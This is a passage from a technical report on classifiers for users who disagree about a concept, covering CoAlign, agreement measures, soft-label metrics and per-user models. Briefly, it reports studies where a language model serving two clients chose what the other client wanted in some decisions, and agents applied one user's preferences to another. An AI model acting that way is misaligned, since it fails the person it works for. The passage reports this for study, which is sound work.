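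If the two users want different labels for "I love Islam", the loop can't finish, because the global model can match at most one of them and a conflict will remain after every round. A developer should therefore limit the number of rounds and then ask the users about any inputs still in conflict.

The number of checks grows with the square of the number of concepts. Adding ten concepts one after another takes 45 comparisons with earlier concepts, and adding a hundred takes 4,950. Local models take little computing time, so that may not be the main problem. But a person has to label each new difference, and the earlier user may have left the project by then. The bounds on the number of repairs hold only for linear models, so they don't help plan this work for a neural network.

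A developer could avoid the checks by training a separate small model for each concept. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, gave each of four annotators a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared language model. The adapters reproduced each person's labels and explanations better than prompts did. But *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) found that, on one hate-speech dataset, separately trained adapters did no better than its own shared approach. With separate models, each user may also have to collect labels that another user has already supplied.

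### What the experiments found

Khani and Ribeiro first tested CoAlign on six concepts that AdaTest had supposedly repaired. They had trained the classifier, a 2019 language model called RoBERTa-Large, to recognise duplicate Quora questions, and it was 92.2% accurate. Starting from AdaTest's labels, they used CoAlign to find about five more kinds of error in each concept. For example, the classifier treated questions about becoming "a mysterious person" and "someone with no mystery" as duplicates.

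In the interference experiment described earlier, the researchers checked 50 changed answers for each method and pair of concepts, and between 14 and 38 of each 50 were unusable.

| Concepts | Source of labels | Answers broken | Answers fixed | Inputs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to conflict | CoAlign | 7 | 5 | 38 |
| Likely to conflict | AdaTest | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| More compatible | CoAlign | 9 | 20 | 21 |
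| More compatible | AdaTest | 18 | 18 | 14 |

The last column follows from the others. A question pair is either a duplicate or not, so every changed answer with a clear label was either broken or fixed. The rest must be inputs that Khani and Ribeiro judged invalid, out of domain or unclear. For the first pair of concepts, only 12 of CoAlign's 50 inputs were usable. Of the usable inputs, the second concept broke 58% with CoAlign's labels and 92% with AdaTest's. For the compatible pair, the figures were 31% and 50%. CoAlign still has the lower share of broken answers, but its advantage is smaller than the raw counts suggest.

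CoAlign's advantage may come partly from having more labels, since it started with AdaTest's labels and added others. The experiment also doesn't show how many answers changed in total. A method that changes few answers and breaks half of them may do less harm than one that changes many and breaks a third.

A second experiment tested whether CoAlign can recover from badly chosen seed examples. The concept consisted of Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". In the seed examples, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative, so a model could predict the label from the product alone. CoAlign started with ten of these reviews and added ten inputs in each of five rounds. For comparison, Khani and Ribeiro trained a model on the same number of random reviews with the same bias. CoAlign and the comparison model both started from a BERT model trained on other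 Amazon reviews.

| Model | Accuracy on biased reviews | Accuracy on the whole concept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Random biased reviews | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoAlign | 94.9% | 94.5% |

The model learned the shortcut from the random reviews. Its accuracy rose by 12 points on similar reviews but fell by 2 points on the whole concept, so testing only on similar reviews would have hidden the drop. CoAlign found the missing cases because the base model didn't share the bias. CoAlign's local model would label a complaint about battery life positive and the base model would label it negative, so GPT-3 soon produced reviews of that kind.

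The comparison favored CoAlign, because the biased reviews contained no counterexample for the other method to learn from. A person who had noticed the pattern could have written a few negative battery reviews by hand. The labels in CoAlign's rounds also came from a simulated user, a RoBERTa-Large model with 98.6% accuracy on held-out reviews. Its labels didn't vary with fatigue or a changing idea of the concept, as a person's might. If the base model had shared the bias, the two models would have given the same wrong answers, and only the occasional checks of inputs on which they agreed could have exposed the errors.

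Khani and Ribeiro also tested the selection rule without GPT-3. They compared it mainly with uncertainty sampling, which picks the inputs whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence. Each method chose inputs from an existing pool, and the models learned several concepts at once. One task was natural language inference with two concepts, and the other was sentiment in reviews from four product categories. The results are averages of ten runs.

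| Accuracy | Random | Uncertainty | Local–global difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, average | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Inference, worst concept | 87.7% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Reviews, average | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Reviews, worst concept | 85.3% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

CoAlign's selection rule beat uncertainty sampling by at most 0.3 points, and by only 0.1 for the worst concept in each task. Uncertainty sampling needs no local models, so a developer with a large pool of relevant unlabelled texts gains little from CoAlign's rule. Local models are more useful when no such pool exists and a language model has to write the inputs, or when the developer needs to check an earlier user's concept without that user's help.

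These results all come from models that are several generations old. A current language model would probably write more varied inputs than GPT-3 and cover more of a concept. Current classifiers may also start with fewer of these errors, so the size of the benefit today is unknown. Khani and Ribeiro tested only classification. They suggest that for generated text, each user's local model could judge whether an output fits the concept, but they did not test this.

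### Users who are unsure of their own concept

Four people took part in the pilot study, one computer scientist and three with no knowledge of AI. Each worked alone on a single concept for five to seven rounds, and all said that the model had moved closer to what they wanted. The sentences became steadily harder to label. One participant started with "men are superior to women" as an example of a toxic statement and later had to label "Men have caused most of the wars". By the end, all four had reached sentences they couldn't label with confidence.

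Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign of success, because the clear cases were settled and only the boundary was left. The loop also leads users towards the inputs they label least reliably. If users have to give a definite answer, their guesses enter the training data and may later look like disagreements with other users. This is another reason to offer "can't tell" as an answer.

More recent tools help people write down their concept as they work it out. *Co-DETECT* (2025) starts with a draft codebook, the written instructions for labelling, and 500 to 1,000 texts. GPT-4.1 labels each text and rates its confidence in the label. Where its confidence is low, it also proposes a rule of the form "when this occurs, do that". The tool groups similar proposals, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turns each group into a more general rule. The user accepts, edits or ignores these rules, and GPT-4.1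 labels the texts again with the new codebook.

Ten people tried the tool on their own research tasks, though five of them were co-authors of the paper. Nine said it might help them find edge cases they hadn't known about, but four worried that it would overlook others. Three participants checked 41 texts and found that the suggested descriptions fitted 33 of them. The worry about missed cases seems justified, since the tool searches only where the language model's reported confidence is low and would therefore miss a shortcut that produces confident mistakes.

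*Co-DETECT* also tested whether one round of new rules improved GPT-4.1's labels on existing datasets. The F1 scores rose but remained low. They went from 0.21 to 0.25 for hate speech, from 0.28 to 0.30 for negative emotions, and from 0.03 to 0.33 for positive emotions. The gain was largest for positive emotions because the original codebook had led the model to miss nearly all of them.

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, apply a similar idea to images. They interviewed five professional content moderators, who found it easy to sketch a concept but slow and frustrating to find borderline images to test it. Their system first splits a concept such as "healthy food" into smaller categories, which the user includes or excludes. It then shows groups of images that all raise the same question, such as whether a salad with a creamy sauce still counts. The user labels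 them and comments on any that the classifier got wrong. A language model then drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces the user's labels from all rounds, which works like a regression test within one person's concept.

Nine people without moderation experience took part in 18 sessions of 90 minutes. Each person used the system for one concept and, for another concept, searched for images and edited the definition by hand. The concept "paid to play" meant images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. At the end of each session, participants labelled 200 test images, and each classifier was scored against the labels of the person who made it. The table compares F1 for a classifier that had only the initial description with F1 after the session.

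| Concept | Method | Initial description | After the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | By hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | By hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Participants found that the system took less effort and was less stressful than working by hand, and all nine preferred it. The classification results are harder to interpret, because each row covers only four or five people. Before either method had changed it, the classifier for healthy food scored 0.48 by one group's labels and 0.82 by the other's. Its precision, the share of the images it accepted that the participant also accepted, was 33% in one group and 73% in the other.

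People who started with the same name and short description ended up with very different ideas of healthy food. The tool could have caused part of this difference, because the participants who had spent 45 minutes on borderline images were also stricter. If a tool can shift a person's concept this much, developers should have all users settle their concepts in the same way before comparing labels. Neither *Co-DETECT* nor Wang and colleagues tested training one classifier on two people's finished concepts.

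### Tests with users in conflict

Khani and Ribeiro didn't test this with people either, and such experiments remain scarce. The closest recent one uses simulated policies. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) studied Mastodon, a social network of independent servers whose administrators set their own moderation rules. They trained a classifier for harmful posts on each of 50 servers, with 128 labelled posts per server. In their system, FedMod, each server repeatedly averages its model's weights with those of two servers that discuss similar topics. Sharing weights this way raised the average F1 from 0.63 to 0.71.

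The labels came from Perspective, an automated service that scores how harmful a text is, and servers normally counted a post as harmful if it scored above 0.5. When Zia and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8 on half of the servers, F1 on the other half fell by 2.7%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). But this conflict was mild, because the two policies differed on only about 5% of all posts (7.5% scored above 0.5 and 2.7% above 0.8).

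In a harsher test, some servers reversed every label. When a quarter of the servers did this, F1 on the rest fell by 8.2% but was still 4.7% higher than if each had trained alone. When half did, sharing was worse than training alone. Both tests involve literal disagreement, since the policies give the same post different labels. Neither test covers conflict rates between 5% and 100%, where most real groups of users probably fall.

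Reversed labels also show how a malicious user could do harm, as Zia and colleagues point out, and CoAlign has no safeguard against such users. Its check would detect a harmful concept that contradicts an earlier one, but would accept one covering inputs that no earlier concept covers. So someone has to review new concepts before they reach the global model.

Other recent studies measure interference by comparing a shared system with one that serves a single goal. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems. Final accuracy was 0.535 when accuracy was the only objective and 0.359 when the model trained on other objectives too. Without the single-objective run, unstable training could have explained the low score.

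*When Goals Leak Across Relationships* (2026) used a similar control for a language model that served two clients in turn. It counted only decisions that the model got right when it had no information about the other client. With both clients' information in its context, the model departed from the current client's objective in 22% of 150 decisions, and in 11% it chose what the other client wanted. Labelling the information by person may not prevent this. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), AI agents sometimes applied one user's preferences to another even though the agents' instructions labelled each user's preferences.

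These two studies concern information that a model reads while it works, so retraining on better labels isn't the remedy. But the control applies directly to classifiers. A developer can train a second version of the global model without the second user's labels and compare it with the original on the first user's test inputs.

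## Measuring how much users disagree

Some conflicts remain after a developer has repaired the interference, and the next step is to measure how large they are. Agreement between two users is a different quantity from the distance between a model and its users. The choice of measure matters because a model can reproduce the overall split of opinion perfectly while getting every individual wrong.

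### Agreement between two users

The simplest measure is the conflict rate, which was 12% for the two users in the earlier example. The conflict rate can be low by chance, because two users who each call only a few comments toxic will agree on most comments even if they pick the toxic ones at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines it as

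κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of inputs on which the users agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For two users who label everything, Dₒ is the conflict rate. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both users' pooled labels differ. If the pool has n labels, n₁ of them "toxic" and n₀ "not toxic", Dₑ is 2n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)).

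The table applies these formulas to three invented pairs of users, each with 120 conflicts in 1,000 comments. The last column gives the share of comments that both users called toxic, out of those that at least one did.

| Pair | Both toxic | Only A | Only B | Neither | Conflict rate | κ | α | Agreement on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments common | 440 | 60 | 60 | 440 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 79% |
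| Toxic comments rare | 40 | 60 | 60 | 840 | 12% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 25% |
| A stricter than B | 100 | 120 | 0 | 780 | 12% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 45% |

When toxic comments are rare, each user calls 10% of comments toxic, so they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. They actually agree on 88%, which gives a κ of 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low κ the kappa paradox. The low κ is still informative here, because both users chose only 40 of the 160 comments that either called toxic. That disagreement matters a great deal if the classifier is meant to find toxic comments.

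The error floor, however, depends only on the conflict rate and is 6% for all three pairs. To find out how well one classifier could serve both users, a developer therefore needs the conflict rate, and κ can't replace it. Other corrections for chance may reverse κ's ranking of the pairs. For example, Gwet's AC1, which James describes as more stable when labels are unbalanced, is 0.76 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second.

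κ and α differ for the third pair because κ uses each user's own mix of labels and α uses the pooled mix. James treats the two as equivalent for two labellers with no missing labels, but that is only approximately true, and only when both use each label about equally often. With two users and two labels, it is best to publish the four counts, since readers can calculate any coefficient from them.

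Missing labels cause larger errors. Suppose A labels 1,000 comments and calls 100 toxic, while B labels only the first 100 comments and agrees with A on all of them, calling ten toxic. If the software stores B's blanks as "not toxic", the conflict rate rises from 0% to 9% and κ falls from 1 to 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha avoids this by using only inputs with at least two labels, provided the software stores blanks as missing.

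A small overlap also makes the estimate imprecise. Six conflicts in 50 shared inputs and 120 in 1,000 both give a rate of 12%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 24% for the first and 10% to 14% for the second. James recommends always reporting such intervals and warns that there are no generally accepted thresholds for calling a κ "moderate" or "substantial".

The meaning of a low value also depends on the task. In the Hemingway annotations described earlier, Öhman and colleagues report alphas from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which would be too low to use under the usual guidelines. But the annotators could give each passage up to three emotions, and several could be right at once.

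A classifier can agree with users more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on accuracy, though people sometimes treat it as one. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue this, and a small calculation shows why. If 75% of users answer yes to every input and 25% answer no, two random users agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A classifier that always answers yes agrees with a random user 75% of the time. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 25%, which is below the 37.5% rate at which users disagree with each other.

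### How divided users are on one input

The soft label for an input records the share of users who chose each answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in predicting disagreement. In one of its examples, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four people rated how sarcastic the answer was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). Their ratings were 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label gives 0.5 to rating 1, 0.25 each to ratings 2 and 3, and 0 to the rest.

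Entropy condenses this distribution into one number:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when users split evenly across all the labels. For the four ratings, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. The maximum for six labels is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.58. Developers can use it to rank inputs and review the most divisive ones first.

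Entropy doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are. Ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 6 would also give 1.5 bits, though those four people disagree much more. Öhman and colleagues recommend separating disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about its strength. On a scale where 0 means absent, ratings of 0, 0, 3, 3 and of 1, 1, 3, 3 both have an entropy of 1 bit, but the first group disagrees about whether the emotion is present, while the second disagrees only about how strong it is.

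Small samples make estimated entropy too low, as they do the estimated error floor. If users are evenly split between two labels, the true entropy is 1 bit, but the average estimate from three random labellers is only 0.69 bits. Inoshita gives the approximate bias as −(K − 1)/(2n ln 2), where K is the number of labels actually used and n is the number of labellers. With three labellers and five labels, the bias is about −1 bit.

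The number of labellers needed depends on the purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs that 100 people each had labelled for entailment. He trained models on soft labels from 3 to 100 of these people and compared them with a model trained on majority labels. Ten labellers per pair gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the full label distribution, because the match depends mostly on the share of the most common label. Predicting which pairs people disagree about most took about 20 to 50 labellers, because it also depends on the shares of the less common labels. Most benchmarks have three to five labellers per item. Kohli expects the difference between the two purposes to hold for other tasks, but not these exact numbers.

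This problem arises when the labellers are a sample from a larger group. If a classifier serves exactly four users and all four have labelled an input, their soft label covers the whole population, though it may still include labelling mistakes.

### How far a model is from its users

Many classifiers return a probability for each label, and a developer can compare these with the soft label. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences:

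M = Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where p is the soft label and q the model's prediction. If the model is certain that the reply to Steve deserves a 1, the distance is |0.5 − 1| + |0.25 − 0| + |0.25 − 0| = 1.0. The possible range is 0 to 2.

The Manhattan distance treats a rating of 2 and a rating of 6 as equally different from 1. The Wasserstein distance suits an ordered scale better because it measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Here a quarter of the probability has to move one step, from 1 to 2, and another quarter two steps, from 1 to 3, so the distance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75.

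Both of these measures compare groups. To measure the error per user, Leonardelli and colleagues compare each person's rating tₖ with the rating rₖ that the model predicts for that person. For labels without an order, the error is the share of users whose label is wrong. For ordered ones, it is

(1/a) · Σₖ |tₖ − rₖ| / s

where a is the number of users and s the range of the scale, 5 in this case. The table applies all four measures to models that give everyone the same answer with complete certainty.

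| Model's answer | Manhattan | Wasserstein | Users whose rating is wrong | Average distance per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 75% | 15% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 100% | 45% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 4.25 | 100% | 85% |

The Manhattan distance is the same for an answer of 4 as for an answer of 6, and the Wasserstein distance is the same for 1 as for 2. When a model gives one answer with certainty, the Manhattan distance is exactly twice the share of users whose answer it gets wrong, so the lowest distance such a model can reach is twice the error floor.

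Now suppose a model predicts a separate rating for each user but mixes up the users, predicting 3, 1, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 3, 1 and 2. The predicted soft label is still exactly right, so both distances are zero. But all four users' ratings are wrong, by an average of 30% of the scale. A developer whose model predicts each user's rating separately therefore has to measure the error per user.

Earlier rounds of the competition used cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log₂ qₖ. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped it because earlier research had found that it behaves in several counterintuitive ways. In the example, a model that predicts the soft label exactly scores 1.5 bits, the entropy of the soft label, instead of zero, so even a perfect model scores worse on a dataset with more disagreement. A model that puts all its probability on 1 has an infinite cross-entropy, because it gives zero probability to ratings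 that two people gave. If it instead gives each of the other five ratings a probability of 0.1%, its cross-entropy is about 5.0 bits, and at 1% each it is about 3.4 bits. Between those two cases, the Manhattan distance only falls from 1.00 to 0.96.

The maximum Wasserstein distance is 5 on a six-point scale and 10 on a scale from −5 to 5, so Leonardelli and colleagues warn against comparing it across datasets. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes *soft accuracy*, Σₖ min(pₖ, qₖ), which equals 1 − M/2. Soft accuracy is the share of the users' distribution that the model predicts correctly, and it is 50% for the model that is certain of 1.

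Soft accuracy is provably never higher than a popular alternative, 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the distributions of users' labels and model predictions with their average. The alternative can therefore be misleadingly high. If 60% of users call a comment toxic and the model predicts 40%, the alternative is 0.97 even though the model favours the minority's label, while soft accuracy is 0.80.

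Some standard measures favour the wrong model when people disagree. Calibration error compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, but usually counts only the majority label as right. A model that gives "entailment" a probability of 62% when 62% of people choose it is therefore scored as underconfident. In Kohli's experiment, the model trained on majority labels had the lower calibration error (0.036 against 0.098), although the model trained on soft labels was closer to people's answers on every measure that used the full distribution.

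### Scoring a classifier against stable opinions

A forum has to delete a comment or keep it, even if its classifier predicts that users are split 60 to 40. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore score the classifier's single decision against each person's opinion. They first try to remove accidental errors, such as clicking the wrong button, so that these don't lower the classifier's score. They aim to recover each person's *primary label*, the one the person would choose most often if they labeled the same input many times without remembering their earlier answers.

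The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p_flip, the probability that a label differs from the person's primary label. If people contradict themselves on a share r of repeated inputs, then r = 2·p_flip·(1 − p_flip), because a contradiction needs one normal answer and one slip. Solving this gives p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
2. Correct the observed shares. With K possible labels, the estimated share of people whose primary label is y is

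   p*(y) = max( p(y) − p_flip/(K − 1), 0 ) / ( 1 − K·p_flip/(K − 1) )

3. Draw at least ten labels per input from the corrected distribution.
4. Score the classifier's answer against each of these labels with any ordinary measure, such as accuracy.

Gordon and colleagues demonstrate this on a set of comments from Google's Jigsaw unit with 100,696 repeated labels. Few people had labelled the same comment more than twice, so they pooled comments with similar levels of disagreement. In the group where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p_flip of about 0.18. For a comment with six toxic labels and four non-toxic ones, the formula then gives about 65% toxic and 35% non-toxic. The paper's worked example gives 54% and 28% and sets aside the remaining 18% as slips, which leaves nearly the same ratio.

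The correction always moves the distribution towards the majority. If 10% of people chose a label and p_flip is also 10%, the method counts all of their choices as slips.

For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues predict each person's labels from those of people with similar patterns and treat the prediction errors as slips. This method is less reliable because it also counts unusual but firm opinions as slips. On the Jigsaw data, it gave an average p_flip of 0.163 instead of 0.122.

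An "oracle" that always gives the majority label scores 100% in an ordinary evaluation. The table gives its scores against individual people's labels, before and after the correction. The toxicity and adult-content figures use repeated labels, and the others use predicted ones.

| Task | All labels counted | Slips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (AUC) | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
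| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in context (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The paper's best-known result, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.73 for toxicity, compares the best published model with the oracle. For a single model, a popular design from a public competition, AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and recall, the share of toxic labels that it matched, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. That model is now old, but a better one would not change the oracle's scores, because they come from the labels alone.

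The oracle's scores are also not all strict upper limits, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. No model can beat the majority label on accuracy. But AUC measures how well a model ranks comments, so a model that ranks them by the share of people who find them toxic can score higher than an oracle that outputs only yes or no. The real model's recall was also slightly higher than the oracle's 0.494. The size of the fall also depends on how p_flip is estimated, since the oracle's AUC was 0.806 with the method for datasets without repeats.

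To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues used 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, and took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the original accuracy and the accuracy calculated from these answers, and 36% of the gap for AUC. It assumes that people who change their answers have one real opinion, but some may be content with either label.

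Inoshita later used a related model of slips for the error-floor estimates described above. Removing slips lowered the simplest estimate but could raise the others, because the correction interacts with their adjustments for small samples. Depending on the method, 38% to 103% of the classifier's error appeared to be unavoidable. A figure above 100% would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible one, so at least some of these estimates must be wrong.

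### What to report beside the average

Suppose a classifier's error rate is 4% by A's labels and 14% by B's, and the two users have a conflict rate of 12%. The average error is 9% and the error floor is 6%. Better training could remove at most three points from the average, and B gets more than three times as many wrong answers as A. Readers can't learn either fact from the average alone, so a report should also give the worst-served user's error and the error floor.

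When a classifier has many users, the highest error rate measured for any of them is partly due to chance. If ten users all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests each on 50 inputs, the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 17%. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* points out more generally that many common measures of performance gaps between groups are statistically biased. One remedy is to identify the worst-served user on half of the test inputs and measure that user's error on the other half.

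A similar split makes the estimate of the error floor more trustworthy. If a developer uses the same few labels to estimate the floor and to score the classifier, a labeling mistake affects both. Inoshita divides each input's annotators into two groups, estimates the floor from one and scores the classifier against the other. He also reports the range across estimation methods separately from the confidence interval, and accepts a claim only if it holds at the cautious end of both. Testing more inputs narrows the confidence interval, but the methods' estimates will still differ if each input has only three labels.

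### When labellers start from an AI's suggestion

All these measures assume that users formed their opinions independently. Many labelling tools now show people a model's suggestion first, which saves time but may lead them towards the same answer. The conflict rate would then fall even though nobody's concept had changed.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) tested this question with 18 people and 30 videos from a surveillance dataset. Participants marked when each event began and ended, named it and judged whether it was normal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with editable suggestions from a model. This produced 180 sessions, six for each video.

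| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between pairs of people (1 = identical) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Entropy of event names | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Entropy of normal/abnormal judgements | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With the model's suggestions, people worked 23% faster and agreed more, mostly about when events started and ended. The variety of event names hardly changed. Participants relabelled half of all suggested segments and left only 24% unchanged, so they weren't simply accepting the suggestions. But nobody deleted a suggestion, and people who correct one may still end up closer to it than if they had worked without it.

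Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made labelling faster and more uniform, but say their results don't prove that meaningful disagreement survived. The study was small, and total entropy can stay the same even if a model replaces one minority view with another. The results are also hard to transfer to text classification, where users usually choose only a label, not start and end times. A developer who uses suggestions can check their effect by having users label a random sample of inputs without suggestions and comparing the conflict rates.

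## Training one model that can give different users different answers

Adding the user's name to the input removes the error floor, because two users' labels for the same text no longer contradict each other. The input can also contain the user's written policy for the classifier instead of the name. Interference is still possible because the same weights produce both users' answers.

### One extra feature per user

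Suppose the three-weight model is trained on [1, 1, 0], which user A labels as 2 and user B labels as 0. If the model's input doesn't identify the user, the best least-squares answer is 1, which is wrong for both.

Now add two features. The first is 1 when the model answers A and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for B. The training data become [1, 1, 0, 1, 0] with the label 2 and [1, 1, 0, 0, 1] with the label 0. The minimum-norm fit is again a combination of the labelled inputs, with multipliers a and b that satisfy

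3a + 2b = 2
2a + 3b = 0

This gives a = 1.2 and b = −0.8, so the weights are [0.4, 0.4, 0, 1.2, −0.8]. A gets 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2 and B gets 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0, which match both labels exactly.

But the last two weights apply to every input. On [0, 0, 1], which neither user has labelled, the model outputs 1.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Because the users disagree about one input, the model now scores every input 2 points higher for A than for B. More labels can't fix this, because any weights that fit the disputed input must give A's feature a weight exactly 2 higher than B's. If both users label [0, 0, 1] as 0, for example, no set of weights fits all four labels. The model is too small to represent both concepts, as was the classifier that gave each word a single score.

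A larger model can weigh the same feature differently for different users. Let s be a set of three shared weights, and let each user have three more of their own, so that A's answer is (s + a)·x and B's is (s + b)·x. The minimum-norm fit to the two conflicting labels is

s = [1/3, 1/3, 0], a = [2/3, 2/3, 0], b = [−1/3, −1/3, 0]

The totals are [1, 1, 0] for A and [0, 0, 0] for B. The model still outputs 2 for A and 0 for B on the disputed input, but it now outputs 0 for both users on [0, 0, 1]. Its outputs for A and B differ only on inputs that share a feature with the disputed input.

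The shared weights still let one user's labels affect the other's answers. If A also labels [0, 1, 1] as 2, B's answer on that input moves from 0 to 0.5, though B has never labelled it. This helps if B agrees with A about that input. If he disagrees, it interferes with his concept, but one label from him corrects it, which was impossible when the two users had to share every weight.

A neural network that receives the user's name and the text can learn such combinations of user and word. With few labels per user, though, a constant shift in a user's scores may be the simplest function that fits the labels. A developer can check for this shift by comparing the two users' scores on texts unrelated to their disagreement.

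### One output per person or per group

The usual neural version of this design has an *encoder*, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each person, which predicts that person's label from those numbers. The standard reference is *Dealing with Disagreements* by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022). Everyone's labels train the encoder, so people with few labels benefit from other people's labels.

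They still need enough labels to train their own output layer, and many people in large datasets have too few. The 82 annotators of the emotion dataset GoEmotions each labelled between 3 and about 4,800 texts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives one output to each group of like-minded annotators. The method calculates Cohen's kappa (κ) for every pair of annotators on the texts both have labelled, uses 1 − κ as the distance between them, and clusters the annotators, usually into three groups. Each output learns from its group's majority labels. Among the 11 annotators of a set of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, one had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, so grouping gave the output representing the second person more labels to learn from.

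Belay and colleagues tested 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Only 15 of them allow groups to be compared with individuals. The table shows the published F1 scores, in percent, averaged over those 15 datasets. A model trained on majority labels averaged 52.7.

| Design | One output per person | One output per group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 |
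| Shared encoder, one joint output layer | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Shared encoder, separate output layers | 57.2 | 64.1 |

Sharing an encoder helped, and so did grouping. However, part of the lead over the majority-label model comes from three of the 15 datasets, where that model's training evidently failed. On those three, it scored almost exactly what it would have scored by always returning the most common label. For tweets in Mozambican Portuguese, 66% of which are neutral, both scores are 26.5. Without the three datasets, the lead of the best grouped design shrinks from about 12 points to about 6.

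A more serious limitation is that Belay and colleagues take a vote over the group outputs and compare the winner with the majority label of all annotators. A higher score therefore means that the model predicts the majority better, but doesn't show whether any individual gets the answer they want. Someone whose views nobody shares is still put in one of the three groups, where the others can outvote them. Grouping suits a developer who has labels from a large crowd. For four or five users who have each labelled hundreds of texts, separate outputs are practical and don't force anyone into a group. In either case, the system has to return the output for the user asking or for their group, because averaging the outputs would remove the differences between people.

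### How well models predict individual people

In the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organised, teams predicted the soft label of each item in one task and the label each named annotator had chosen in the other. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on some or all of four datasets. The table shows results for the second task, which directly tested predictions for individuals. The scores for irony and inference are shares of wrong labels, and those for sarcasm and paraphrase are average distances as a fraction of the rating scale. Lower is better for both.

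| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator (average) | Always the most frequent label | Best system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in replies, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 35% |
| Irony in online replies, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 78% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 | 64% |

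The best systems came close to the ratings of four people who had each judged hundreds of question pairs. On the irony data, which had 506 annotators, only the winning system was significantly better than always giving the most frequent label. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the number of annotators made the task hard, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had more annotators, with fewer labels each, and the best system gained far more there. A yes-or-no label in one of nine languages may contain less information about a person's habits than a rating on a six-point scale. The two small datasets also had test sets of only 50 items, so the exact scores on them are uncertain.

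The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained further on more than 40 datasets in which people disagree, and then on each competition dataset. Its prompt contained as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. A smaller model, twinhter, did best on both datasets with four annotators. It applied the user-as-input principle directly by treating each pair of text and annotator as a separate training example.

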